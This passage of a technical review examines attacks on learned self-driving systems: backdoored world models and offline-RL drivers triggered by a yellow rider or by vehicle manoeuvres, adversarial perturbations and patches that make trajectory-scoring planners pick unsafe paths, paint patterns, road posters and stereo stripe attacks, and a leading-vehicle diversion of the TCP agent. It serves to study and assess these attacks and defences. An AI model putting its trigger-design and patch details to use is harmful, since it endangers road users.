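The backdoor clearly affects the planned path. In a looser test, which also allowed clips with the rider in only some of the input frames, the joint rate fell to 64.8%, still far above the clean model's 5.7%. The team interprets the drop as a sign that the backdoor works more reliably when the rider stays in view. But the looser test mixed different amounts of exposure, so 64.8% is not the success rate for partial exposure alone.

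The table also allows a rough check of how the attack works. When the tampered model kept the rider in its forecast, the plan still drove on in

(90.3 − 86.2) / (100 − 92.5) ≈ 55%

of cases. The same calculation for the clean model gives about 6%. So the backdoor seems to affect the plan even when the predicted pictures look right, which is possible because the planner reads the features and not the pictures. A developer who only watched the forecasts for missing riders could overlook some of the failures. The 55% may rest on very few clips, though. All but one of the percentages in the first two rows fit a test set of 80, in which case the tampered model kept the rider in only six.

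Ordinary quality checks would not have raised suspicion. The tampered model scored 22.8 on a standard measure of how realistic the predicted frames are, compared with 29.5 for the clean model (lower is better). On clips without the rider, the tampered model's waypoints were also slightly closer to the recorded path.

The danger of the counted plans is harder to judge. Shuai and colleagues count a plan as driving on if it ends at least 1.0 ahead of the car, but they give no unit. If the unit is metres, firm braking would usually count as driving on, since a car at 10 m/s needs about 10 m to stop even at a deceleration of 5 m/s². The leftward swerve that the paper presents as the clean model's correct response would also count. The clean model's low score suggests that the team applied a stricter rule.

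The test was also open-loop, with one planner, one kind of trigger and no real rider. A real car would replan as the rider came closer and filled more of the image. Bartoccioni and colleagues found that larger models and more data improved this planner's open-loop scores but did not consistently make it safer in closed loop, so the 86.2% can't be read as a collision rate.

### What the blue rider and the yellow bicycle show

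Shuai and colleagues conclude from the two controls that the backdoor is not a general response to riders or to yellow objects. This is true of the main effect, but the controls' rates of 24.6% and 31.4% are high for objects that should do nothing.

These rates should be compared with the clean model's 12.5%, because even an untampered system sometimes loses track of a rider and drives on. The yellow rider's rate is about 74 percentage points above that baseline, the yellow bicycle's 19 and the blue rider's 12. Neither the colour nor the rider alone reliably activates the backdoor, but each seems to activate it some of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the 12.5% is for the yellow rider, and the paper gives no clean-model rates for the other two objects. The clean model may lose track of a bicycle more easily than a rider.

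If the figures are accurate, the tampered model would endanger cyclists uninvolved in the attack. The backdoor would also be easier to find, because a developer who tested the car around ordinary cyclists would have a fair chance of seeing it fail to yield.

The intended trigger may not be rare either. In a city where a delivery company dresses its riders in yellow, the car would meet it often. The cone attack's designers, by contrast, chose an arrangement they could not find in common driving datasets. The most useful control to add would be a different rider in yellow, such as a commuter in a high-visibility jacket.

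Later work suggests that the weakness is not limited to driving. In simulated control tasks, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) found in *When the World Lies* that a tampered world model could mislead a controller that its user had trained only on clean data, and Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *TrojanWorld* that the effect could continue after the trigger was gone.

### Other cars as the trigger

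A trigger can also be something other vehicles do. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, used the path of a nearby vehicle to corrupt a model that forecasts where other road users will go. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, compared several triggers for such models, including a vehicle's position, a manoeuvre such as braking, and two vehicles moving in step. Position alone worked poorly because ordinary data contain many vehicles in the same place without the planted response, which gives the model contradictory examples. Any passing car could also set the backdoor off. The model learned the two-vehicle trigger much better, but an attacker would need to control both cars.

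Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, applied the idea to driving models that control the car. The models use offline reinforcement learning, so they learn from a fixed collection of scored drives without practising. The paper assumes an attacker who works for an outside annotation company and can alter the recorded actions and scores.

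Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and timing. Two of its basic operators are

- **F**[*a*, *b*] *p*: statement *p* is true at some moment between times *a* and *b*
- **G**[*a*, *b*] *p*: statement *p* is true at every moment between *a* and *b*

Engineers normally use temporal logic to check safety rules, such as "the car always stays out of the crossing while a pedestrian is on it". Several statements joined with "and" can describe what two vehicles do together. Software can then score a drive, with a positive number if it satisfies the description and a negative one if it does not. Chen and colleagues used these scores to sort simulated traffic into triggers and near misses.

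The near misses taught the driver when not to react. Without them, a driver that should have responded to two cars passing at once also responded to a single car, because the two situations look almost the same in its input. In such near-miss traffic, it failed to complete 78% to 100% of its trips. After training that included near misses with normal driving, the failure rate was at most 13%. (The paper calls the near misses "patch trajectories", but they have nothing to do with patches in the sense used here.)

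### Five drivers and six combinations

The study combined three manoeuvres with two planted responses, a sudden left turn and sudden braking. It tested all six combinations at three levels of difficulty on COptiDICE, the strongest of the drivers in normal conditions. When two cars passed it at the same time, COptiDICE failed every trip, whichever response was planted. When one car passed and another overtook, it failed 70% to 100% of trips. It failed 53% to 90% of trips with the most intricate manoeuvre, in which one car braked while another overtook.

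The other four drivers were less consistent. These are the shares of trips that each tampered driver failed to complete, on easy, medium and hard roads:

| Driver | No trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BC (copies recorded driving) | 33%, 45%, 35% | 90%, 71%, 31% |
| BC-safe (copies only the safer drives) | 35%, 48%, 36% | 92%, 73%, 71% |
| BCQ (stays close to recorded actions) | 0%, 28%, 37% | 69%, 83%, 78% |
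| CDT (designed for safe driving) | 15%, 32%, 34% | 73%, 69%, 65% |
| COptiDICE | 0%, 15%, 33% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Chen and colleagues describe the attack on BC as successful, but on hard roads the trigger had no visible effect on BC's failure rate. BC drove badly even without the trigger, so this is weak evidence that it resists the attack. In the near-miss results for the harder roads, the remaining failure rates of 9% to 13% were no higher than the tampered driver's usual rate without the trigger, so they may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

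These experiments ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. It gave the learned drivers their own speed and heading, navigation data and distances to surrounding objects in every direction. The drivers did not process camera images, although the study calls them end-to-end. A camera-based car would first have to detect both vehicles and track their movement, and one with only a front camera could not see a car approaching from behind. The results show that a learned driver can associate a manoeuvre with a harmful action, but not how well that association would hold with real sensors.

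### How often ordinary traffic would match

Chen and colleagues searched a sample of NGSIM, a set of vehicle recordings from four US roads in 2005 and 2006, to find out how rare the manoeuvres are. The three manoeuvres made up between 0.065% and 0.130% of passing events. The researchers consider this rare enough to hide a backdoor.

At a rate of 0.130%, matches are not very rare for a car in daily use. If other vehicles pass the car 50 times a day, it will have one match about every 15 days. A fleet of 10,000 such cars would have about 650 matches a day. Even if only a small share of these led to a sudden turn, the carmaker would probably notice a pattern, though perhaps not before someone was hurt.

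The estimate could be too high or too low. The team searched for vehicles in approximately the right positions but did not run the tampered driver on the recordings, so some matches might not have activated it. The team also had no natural total for the two manoeuvres that involve overtaking, so it used the total number of passing events. On the other hand, the tampered driver responded to a broader trigger than intended. A manoeuvre meant to work only at 60 mph activated the response anywhere from 25 to 80 mph, and adding near misses at other speeds did not narrow the range.

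### Why single frames look normal

Each image in a poisoned BadDreamer clip looks plausible on its own. Some show a street with a rider, and the others are unaltered frames from the original recording, with no rider. The error is that the rider disappears from one frame to the next. Software that tracks objects through the training clips might catch this, but riders also disappear for ordinary reasons, such as passing behind a van.

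A manoeuvre is even harder to spot, because a still image of two cars ahead of a third does not show whether they passed it together, one after the other or not at all. The inspector would have to examine several seconds of movement and judge whether the recorded response made sense.

Messaoud and colleagues reduced the number of recordings a person has to check by grouping them according to the path that followed and checking a few from each group. If half the paths in a group are malicious, seven random picks have a 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, chance of missing all of them. In a set of 9,041 recordings of which 5% were poisoned, checking fewer than 200 gave a 99% chance of finding at least one. The method assumes that a person recognises a malicious path on sight. It also works only when the attacker has altered the paths, and BadDreamer leaves them clean.

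Chen and colleagues tried an automatic version of the same idea, smoothing the recorded actions so that abrupt ones stood out less. Failures fell from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted response was braking, but stayed at 100% when it was the left turn.

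## Image changes that make a planner pick another trajectory

A backdoor can make a driving model swap one manoeuvre for another. Some planners without a backdoor can switch just as abruptly, because they choose their path from a list of candidates.

### Taking the highest score

Li, Yao and colleagues describe one such planner, GTRS, in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025). It has a stock of up to 16,384 trajectories prepared in advance. For each new set of camera images, a network gives every candidate a score, and the planner takes the highest:

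chosen trajectory = the *τᵢ* with the largest *sᵢ*(images)

Some recent planners choose a trajectory by scoring candidates. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) relies on scoring alone, and the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) generates a set of proposals and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

Suppose "keep lane" scores 2.10, "drift left" scores 2.05, and every other trajectory scores much less, so the planner keeps the lane. If a change in the image lowers the first score by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, they become 2.07 and 2.08, and the planner switches to drifting left. It switches because "drift left" gained 0.06 on "keep lane", which is more than the original margin of 0.05. A gain of 0.04 would not have changed the path, and neither would lowering every score by 0.5, because only the differences between scores matter.

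Earlier planners such as UniAD, VAD and Transfuser output a single trajectory directly, according to *AnchDrive* (2025). When the image changes slightly, the waypoints of such a planner move roughly in proportion to the change. If one change moves a waypoint by 5 cm, a change twice as strong moves it by about 10 cm. A planner that picks from a list keeps the same trajectory until the change is strong enough for another trajectory to score higher, and then switches to that one.

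The toy example exaggerates the danger because it has only two serious candidates. Among 16,384 trajectories, the runner-up is probably almost identical to the winner, so swapping them would hardly matter. The important margin is between the winner's score and that of the best-scoring *unsafe* candidate.

*Off the Rails*, a June 2026 study from the University of California, Irvine, builds an attack called DERAIL on this idea. Its appendix derives a condition for a switch. If an image change can move any score by at most Δ, two scores can approach each other by at most 2Δ, so a switch requires

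2Δ > *s*(safe) − *s*(unsafe)

The paper mistakenly presents this as a sufficient condition. Δ limits how far the scores can move, but it doesn't show that they move that far or in the right direction. The inequality is more useful to a defender, because it guarantees that the planner's choice won't change while 2Δ stays below the margin. The team also writes that the margins are small in practice but reports no measurements of them, so the case for the attack depends on the experiments.

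### Faint changes to one camera image

The team attacked DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. DiffusionDrive starts from a fixed set of 20 typical trajectories. According to *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), the planner adds a limited amount of noise to each trajectory, then removes it in a few steps, guided by the scene. Its candidates therefore adapt somewhat to the images. GTRS-DP gives each candidate a single score learned from human driving. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense combine that score with predictions of collisions, driving off the road and other problems.

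The attack is white-box. In the main test, it computed a new perturbation for every scene and applied it only to the front camera's image.

The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. *BLUE* (2026) describes how it works. The planner receives the recorded sensor data once and outputs a four-second trajectory. The benchmark moves a simulated car along that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is roughly

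score = (no collision) × (stayed on the road) × (average of progress, comfort and similar measures)

The first two terms are 0 or 1, so a collision that the car causes reduces the score for that scene to zero.

| Planner | Candidates | Score drop | Collisions, before and after | Left the road, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 60.0% | 1.0%, 38.4% | 2.0%, 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 80.1% | 11.3%, 50.7% | 3.5%, 60.4% |
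| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 72.9% | 9.5%, 45.0% | 0.4%, 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 39.8% | 7.9%, 25.8% | 1.0%, 10.5% |

(The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in its results table that is the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.)

It isn't clear why GTRS-Dense held up best. The appendix argues that a large set of candidates helps the attacker, because more of the unsafe ones will score close to the winner. But GTRS-Dense has the largest set. The main text credits its several safety scores, yet GTRS-Aug has the same kind of scores and did almost as badly as GTRS-DP, which has none.

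An attack that tried to make the image encoder's features as different as possible from normal hardly changed DiffusionDrive's average score, which was 0.92 with the attack and 0.91 without it. Another attack maximised the planner's training error under the same limit on the perturbation and lowered the score by 34.2%. DERAIL, which aims directly at unsafe paths, lowered it by 60.0%. This fits the toy example, in which large changes to the scores have no effect as long as their order stays the same. A planner can therefore look robust in a test only because the attack had the wrong goal.

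Perturbing a side camera's image instead of the front camera's was much less effective against the GTRS planners, whose scores fell by 7% to 19%. DiffusionDrive lost about half its score whichever camera the team attacked. Simple image filters, such as smoothing, reduced DiffusionDrive's score drop from 57.8% to 33.0% at best and made little difference to the GTRS planners.

None of the four planners has a safety filter after the scoring step, which a complete driving system might add.

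### What a NAVSIM collision rate means

*Off the Rails* describes its NAVSIM evaluation as closed-loop, but the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this version of NAVSIM as open-loop testing with simulated outcomes, because the planner plans once and gets no feedback. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, also calls it a non-reactive open-loop simulation.

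A collision rate of 38.4% means that a car following one bad plan for four seconds without replanning would cause a collision in 38.4% of scenes. A real car would replan many times in those four seconds, which would help if the attack failed in some frames.

NAVSIM scores partly predict closed-loop driving performance when there is no attack. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the scores of eight planners with their results in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The two rankings mostly agree, though the planner with the third-best NAVSIM score came fifth in closed loop. It is unknown whether the rankings also agree when planners are under attack.

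### The same planners with a patch

An attacker at the roadside can't alter the whole camera image, so the team also computed patches and pasted them onto vehicles in the recorded images. According to the appendix, it made a separate patch for each log (a recorded drive) and tested each patch on the same scenes used to compute it, which favours the attacker. As a control, the team used patches with a random texture.

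These are the average score drops on one log that the paper calls representative, and on all the logs in the half of the test set the team used. A negative number means the planner did slightly better with the patch.

| Planner | One log, random | One log, computed | All logs, random | All logs, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 9.5% | 18.5% | 0.5% | 13.4% |
| GTRS-DP | −3.5% | 15.2% | −0.1% | 2.9% |
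| GTRS-Aug | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | −1.1% | 26.2% | 0.1% | 3.3% |

GTRS-Dense looks like the most vulnerable planner on the single log but one of the two least vulnerable across all logs, so the single log is evidently not representative. It may also contain only 12 usable scenes, since all its collision rates are multiples of one twelfth. If so, DiffusionDrive caused two collisions with no patch, three with the random patch and four with the computed one. The paper's text says that random patches left the collision rates of all four planners unchanged, but the table contradicts this.

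Across all logs, the computed patches clearly raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate, from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 2.2% for random patches. The rate rose from 2.6% to 9.1% for GTRS-Aug and from 0.7% to 2.9% for GTRS-Dense. For GTRS-DP, it went from 9.3% to 10.7%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

The paper's success rates are a poor measure of the patches' effect because they count any fall in the score as a success. They also appear to count whole logs rather than single scenes. On the single log, a random patch lowered GTRS-Aug's score by 0.01%, and the table records this as a 100% success rate. Over all logs, random patches lowered the score 42% to 55% of the time, about what one would expect if the score were equally likely to rise or fall. The computed patches lowered it 51% to 69% of the time.

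### Why digital success says little about patches

The paper explains the weaker patch results by saying that one patch has to work in many different frames, while the digital attack adapts to each. Another of its experiments suggests that this is only part of the reason. The team also computed a single faint perturbation and added it unchanged to every frame. For DiffusionDrive, the results were:

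| Change to the images | Score drop | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Computed patch | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| The same faint perturbation in every frame | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| A new faint perturbation for each frame | 57.8% | 44.3% |

The last two rows come from a different selection of scenes, so the comparison with the patches is approximate. The score drop is about 16 points smaller with a fixed perturbation than with a new one for each frame, and another 28 points smaller with a patch. For GTRS-DP, the fixed perturbation was as strong as the adaptive one, with a drop of 75.6%. The patch caused a drop of only 2.9%, and a lack of adaptation can't explain that difference.

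The size and position of the patch probably matter more. A patch can change the pixels that affect the scores most only if it happens to cover them, and the pixels it covers change as the vehicle carrying it moves closer or to one side. The way the planner chooses can then magnify the difference, because a relative shift of 0.04 in a scene with a margin of 0.05 leaves the chosen trajectory unchanged. This would also help explain why the results vary so much between logs, although the team did not measure the shifts.

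The success of the fixed perturbation doesn't show that physical attacks are feasible, although *Off the Rails* takes it as a sign that they are. The perturbation is a faint pattern across the camera's whole image, which an object placed in the street can't produce.

Perturbations transferred weakly between planners. A fixed perturbation computed for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78, and one computed for GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's from 0.87 to 0.81. The GTRS planners share the same type of image encoder. The paper reports almost no transfer between GTRS and DiffusionDrive, but its table gives figures only for the GTRS planners. The paper does not report whether patches transfer.

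### A sensible reaction to a false scene

DERAIL makes the planner choose a bad trajectory. A pattern can also change the path when the planner works correctly, by giving it false information about the car's surroundings. For example, if the detector wrongly reports that another vehicle is cutting in, the planner is right to brake.

A defence that compares the planned path with the detected objects could reject a plan that runs into a detected car, but it would allow braking for a falsely detected car.

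*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a paint pattern that makes a vehicle seem to move sideways. As the victim's car approaches, its camera sees the pattern from a different angle in each frame, and the detector places the vehicle a little further towards the car's path each time. The tracker registers this as movement, the prediction module forecasts a cut-in, and the planner brakes. Most patches have to keep producing the same error as the viewing angle changes, but this pattern uses the change in angle to make the error grow.

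The team rendered the pattern onto vehicles in nuScenes recordings and tested three camera-based detectors with two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. In three consecutive frames, the detected position was off by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m. The vehicle's predicted path was off by about 3 m, roughly six times the last detection error, because the prediction module extends the apparent movement into the future.

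On scenes not used to compute the pattern, the victim's planner braked hard in 55.3% of cases with one set of software and 62.2% with the other. The paper's headline figure of 87.5% is seven out of eight scenes for one category of van, and the team tested that pattern on the same scenes they used to compute it.

"Hard braking" here means a deceleration of at least 3 m/s², which is firm but only about a third of the maximum possible on a dry road. Peak deceleration averaged 3.4 m/s² with one set of software and 4.5 m/s² with the other. A driver following too closely could still hit the car.

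The method causes hard braking more often when the error grows steadily. When Ju and colleagues left out the part that enforces steady growth, the final error on one detector fell only from 0.68 to 0.51 m, but the rate of hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with the first set of software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the second. A tracker is evidently more likely to treat an erratic half-metre error as noise.

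The rate would probably be lower on the road, for several reasons. The team selected scenes in which the viewing angle changed a lot and the vehicle was close to the victim's path. Patterns computed for one detector barely worked on another, with a final error of at most 0.13 m. Under the threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the software after the detector, yet the method uses that software to decide which way the vehicle should seem to move. The main results also lack a control with an ordinary paint pattern, and the team did not paint a real vehicle.

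### Posters that create vehicles

Wang and colleagues used posters to make detectors detect vehicles where there were none. The posters come from AdvRoad, a method that makes them look like road surface. The rate for phantom vehicles was highest on one of the six detectors, at 62.6%, and ranged from 37.3% to 60.2% on the others.

These rates are for posters fine-tuned for each image, much as DERAIL's strongest perturbations were. Without this fine-tuning, the rate on the best detector fell from 62.6% to 23.4%. The lower figure is more relevant to a real poster, which has to be printed before the car arrives.

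On one detector, an ordinary photograph of a vehicle created a phantom in 45.1% of attempts, nearly as often as the AdvRoad poster (49.1%). The photograph has no hidden pattern. The detector picks up the visual features of a car in it but not the fact that the car is flat. The poster's main advantage in this case is that a driver is less likely to notice it.

The team also printed a poster and tested it with a detector trained for the team's camera. The success rate was 49.4% in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering mattered less than light, with rates of 40.2% for a wrinkled poster and 43.8% for a partly covered one. The researchers think the road-like design depends on accurate colours, which shade and printing alter. These rates can't be compared directly with the digital ones because the detector, camera and surroundings were different.

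AdvRoad argues that a phantom vehicle close ahead could cause emergency braking or a sudden lane change. This is plausible, but the experiments tested only the detector, without a tracker or planner. AdvRoad counts detections but does not report how many frames in a row a phantom lasted, and a planner might ignore one that flickers.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some cars and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. The distance is

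*Z* = *f* · *B* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the lenses and *d* the shift between the two images, also in pixels. To find *d*, the software has to work out which point in the right image matches a given point in the left one.

Repeating patterns make this ambiguous, because one stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the problem as

*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *n* · *s*)

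where *C* measures how badly two points match, *s* is the spacing of the pattern in the image and *n* is any whole number. Several shifts fit about equally well, and each implies a different distance. Take an imaginary camera for which *f* · *B* is 100. An object at 20 m has a shift of 5 pixels. If the software settles on 3 pixels instead, it reports 33 m, and if it settles on 7, it reports 14 m. The same error of 2 pixels moves the object 13 m away but only 6 m closer.

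Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can use this ambiguity to control the estimated distance with simple repeating patterns, without any machine learning. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. On one commercial camera, the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. They also found the weakness in a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with lidar.

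The conventional algorithms have no learned weights, so training data can't cause the fault in them. Retraining a neural network on more striped objects might not fix the fault if the two images fit several distances equally well.

A repeated pattern alone does not always cause a large error in stereo distance estimates. In one example from *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 m away, and the estimate was 7.1 m. Striped fences and regular railings are also common, and stereo systems would be unusable if every one caused a large error. The size of the error probably depends on the camera, the matching method and the pattern.

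This study traced the effect of an image attack closer to the car's physical movement than the camouflage and poster studies did. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also demonstrated the attack in the CARLA simulator at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

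The braking test covers the error that makes an obstacle seem closer. Making it seem farther away is more dangerous because the car might brake too late. But that error would have to last until the car had almost reached the obstacle, while a false alarm needs to last only half a second. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, also points out that such errors can occur naturally, without an attacker.

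## Complete driving agents: when other components overrule the planner

After a network predicts a trajectory, the controller and, in many systems, hand-written rules still affect where the car goes. Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined how much this matters by attacking complete driving agents instead of networks alone. An agent here is the whole program that reads a simulated car's sensors and sends steering, throttle and brake commands.

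Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three agents, while those meant to steer it changed the network's prediction but not the driven path. In 2026, however, another group reported diverting one of these agents, TCP, onto the wrong road in most attempts.

### Three agents from a public competition

The agents came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition that began in 2019 and runs in the CARLA simulator. Each agent drives a set of routes, and its score on each route is the percentage it completes multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. An agent that completes 90% of a route with a penalty factor of 0.8 scores 72 out of 100.

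Wong and colleagues ran the three agents with the weights, code and settings their developers had submitted. *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) introduced TCP, which uses a single camera and led the leaderboard in May 2022. TCP predicts both waypoints and direct control commands, while NEAT predicts only waypoints and Rails only commands. TCP and NEAT also receive target points, which are satellite coordinates that mark the route, while Rails receives instructions such as "turn right".

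In the threat model, the attacker has white-box access to the network but not to the rest of the agent. The attacker can put a patch on a road, sign or building but can't change it afterwards. The patch doesn't need to be hidden from people, because nobody in the car is watching the road. The group tested a straight road and a right-hand bend in one simulated town. All three agents drove through both without an infraction when there was no patch.

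### All three agents stopped

TCP's controller gets its target speed from the spacing of the waypoints:

target speed = distance between neighbouring waypoints / time between them

If the waypoints are 4 m and half a second apart, the target speed is 8 m/s. If a patch reduces the spacing to 10 cm, the target speed drops to 0.2 m/s and the car practically stops.

With the computed patch on the straight road, TCP stopped in all three trials. It kept driving when there was no patch, when the patch was random noise, and when the computed patch did not account for how the simulator changes colours. A strange object on the road was therefore not enough to make it stop. NEAT and Rails also stopped at their patches, and none of the three agents completed its route.

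Nothing in these agents overruled the false stop, and a rule that did so safely would be hard to write. A car often has good reason to stop, and a rule that cancelled unexpected braking could make it hit a pedestrian. Wu and colleagues mention that some agents with lidar creep forward after a long stop if nothing is ahead. This milder rule might turn a permanent stop into a delay, but none of the three agents in this study uses lidar.

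### Why the steering patches failed

On the straight road, the steering patches were supposed to send the car left into the opposite lane. In the bend, they were supposed to make it go straight on and miss the turn. At first every patch failed. Wong and colleagues then compared the network's output with the command that reached the wheels. In TCP and NEAT, the signal goes through these steps:

1. The patch changes the camera image, and the network's waypoints shift in the direction the attacker wants.
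2. The agent reduces the waypoints to one aim angle, the direction in which the car should steer.
3. A rule compares the waypoints with the next target point. If they point too far away from it, the agent discards the network's angle and uses the direction of the target point.
4. The controller turns the remaining angle into a steering command.

The patches succeeded in the first two steps, but the third cancelled their effect. In simplified form, the rule is

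aim angle = *θ*(network) if |*θ*(network) − *θ*(target)| ≤ limit, otherwise *θ*(target)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next target point is 20 m straight ahead, the limit is 10 degrees, and a patch makes the network aim 20 degrees to the left. The rule replaces the 20 degrees with zero, and the car goes straight. If the car has already drifted 0.8 m to the left, the target point lies about 2 degrees to its right, so the rule steers it back towards the centre of the lane.

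To find out whether stronger patches would have worked, the group bypassed the network and set the aim angle to a constant left turn. Both TCP and NEAT still stayed in their lanes. So even a patch that controlled the prediction perfectly would have failed if it always forced the same prediction.

The developers included the rule to correct ordinary errors in the network's predictions, not to stop attackers. It works against a patch because the satellite position doesn't depend on the camera image. The protection therefore depends on accurate satellite data, which the attacker can't alter under the threat model.

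### With the rule switched off

The group then disabled the rule and repeated the attacks.

| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patch, rule on | Steering patch, rule off | Constant left turn, rule off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Stopped | Stayed in lane | Left its lane | Left its lane |
| NEAT | Stopped | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane | Left its lane |
| Rails | Stopped | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

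For TCP, this is good evidence that the rule was what had stopped the attack. TCP has another feature that might have helped. Wu and colleagues designed it to blend two steering commands, one that the controller derives from the waypoints and one that the network predicts directly:

steering = 0.7 · (preferred command) + 0.3 · (other command)

TCP favors the command derived from the waypoints on a straight road and the directly predicted command in a turn. An error that affects only the waypoints therefore loses most of its influence in a turn. This was evidently not enough to protect TCP without the rule. Both predictions use the same image features, so the patch may have disturbed both.

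Wong and colleagues suggest that NEAT stayed in its lane because of its controller. It is a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error changes:

steering = *K*₁ · error + *K*₂ · accumulated error + *K*₃ · rate of change

If the accumulated error has a large weight, a brief disturbance has little effect on the steering. But the last column of the table shows that the controller passed on a constant left turn, so it can't block every disturbance. The patch had only weakened the right turn that NEAT predicted in the bend, which may have been too small a change.

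The design of *NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) could explain why the change was small. The network averages nine predictions for each waypoint and tends to produce a smooth path towards the target point. In a version with a shorter planning horizon, the waypoints did not bend sharply enough for the controller to carry out some manoeuvres. A change in the plan can therefore fail to affect how the car drives, even when no rule rejects it.

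The paper announces both kinds of attack on all three agents but gives only stopping results for Rails. Steering results for Rails would have been a useful comparison, because it receives no target points and so can't have a rule of this kind.

### Impossible at 30% of locations

Wong and colleagues conclude from the routes in the competition's driving scenarios that the satellite rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town. They don't explain the calculation. The figure presumably varies with the road because the rule depends on where the next target point lies.

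Attacks may still fail at the other 70%. The rule alone does not exclude an attack there, but a patch would have to change the prediction strongly enough, and for long enough, to get through the controller. The group tried steering patches at only two places, and they failed at both with the rule on.

### What target points do to the network itself

Target points also affect what the network learns. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained two versions of a CARLA driver called TransFuser. One received target points, which lie in the centre of the lane about 30 m apart on average, and the other received only instructions such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed from them, while the other completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

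The team then forced cars out of their lanes to see how they recovered. Networks with target points planned a path towards the nearest one, even from positions unlike anything in their training data. The recorded driver always passes through the target points, so steering towards them is an easy shortcut to learn. Doing so regularly brings the car back to the middle of the lane, and it may partly protect against a patch before any hand-written rule applies.

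The shortcut fails when the next point is beyond a turn. If the point is 15 m ahead and 15 m to the right, the straight line to it cuts across the corner at 45 degrees. Jaeger and colleagues show night-time examples in which TCP and TransFuser cut a turn this way and drove into the opposite lane, with no attacker involved.

Wong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that satellite rules can cause errors, although it is about a habit that the networks learned, not the rule in the agents' code. Because the geometry is the same, a rule that steers straight at a distant target point would also cut the corner. Its developers therefore have to limit when it applies, so it can't protect the car everywhere.

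### A leading vehicle that diverted TCP

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Abdo and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried to lead a self-driving car to a place the attacker chose while the car kept driving normally. In their attack, called JackZebra, a vehicle with a display on its rear drives ahead of the victim. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on TCP and on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model.

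The test used 13 ordinary routes, each with three diversions that led through one, two or three intersections. A run counted as a success if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's destination before time ran out.

| Intersections on the diversion | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Two | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Three | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

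These rates can't be compared directly with the much lower ones in the 2019 hijacking test with black lines, which came from a search.

Longer diversions failed more often, as expected if each intersection carried its own risk. With a 92% chance of success at each, the chance of getting through three would be 0.92³, or about 78%, close to the 10 of 13 in the table. At the same rate, a diversion through ten intersections would succeed less than half the time. The tested trips were short, covering an average of 122.2 m according to an early version of the paper.

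The 39 pairs also amount to fewer than 39 independent tests, because the three diversions in each set start from the same point. However, Sun and colleagues attribute most of the failures to simulator crashes, narrow roads, and traffic or red lights that interfered with the leading vehicle's position. Those failures provide little evidence about the victim's ability to resist.

### What the attacker needs

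To use JackZebra, an attacker must know the victim's driving model or have a closely related one, have images of the area, and keep a vehicle directly in front of the victim through traffic. The victim must rely mainly on its camera, and the passenger must not notice or object. The threat model excluded tampering with satellite signals.

The group slightly relaxed the first requirement by testing patterns made for one version of TCP on two other versions. On four routes, the victim car followed the attacker's route to the end with one of these versions and for 79% to 100% of its length with the other. This shows that the patterns can transfer within one family of models, but it doesn't show that they would work on a different carmaker's system.

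A separate test consisted of 14 runs on the same route, each with a different combination of weather and light. The attack failed in two runs with heavy rain, which blurred the view, and in one with a low sun, whose reflection changed the colours.

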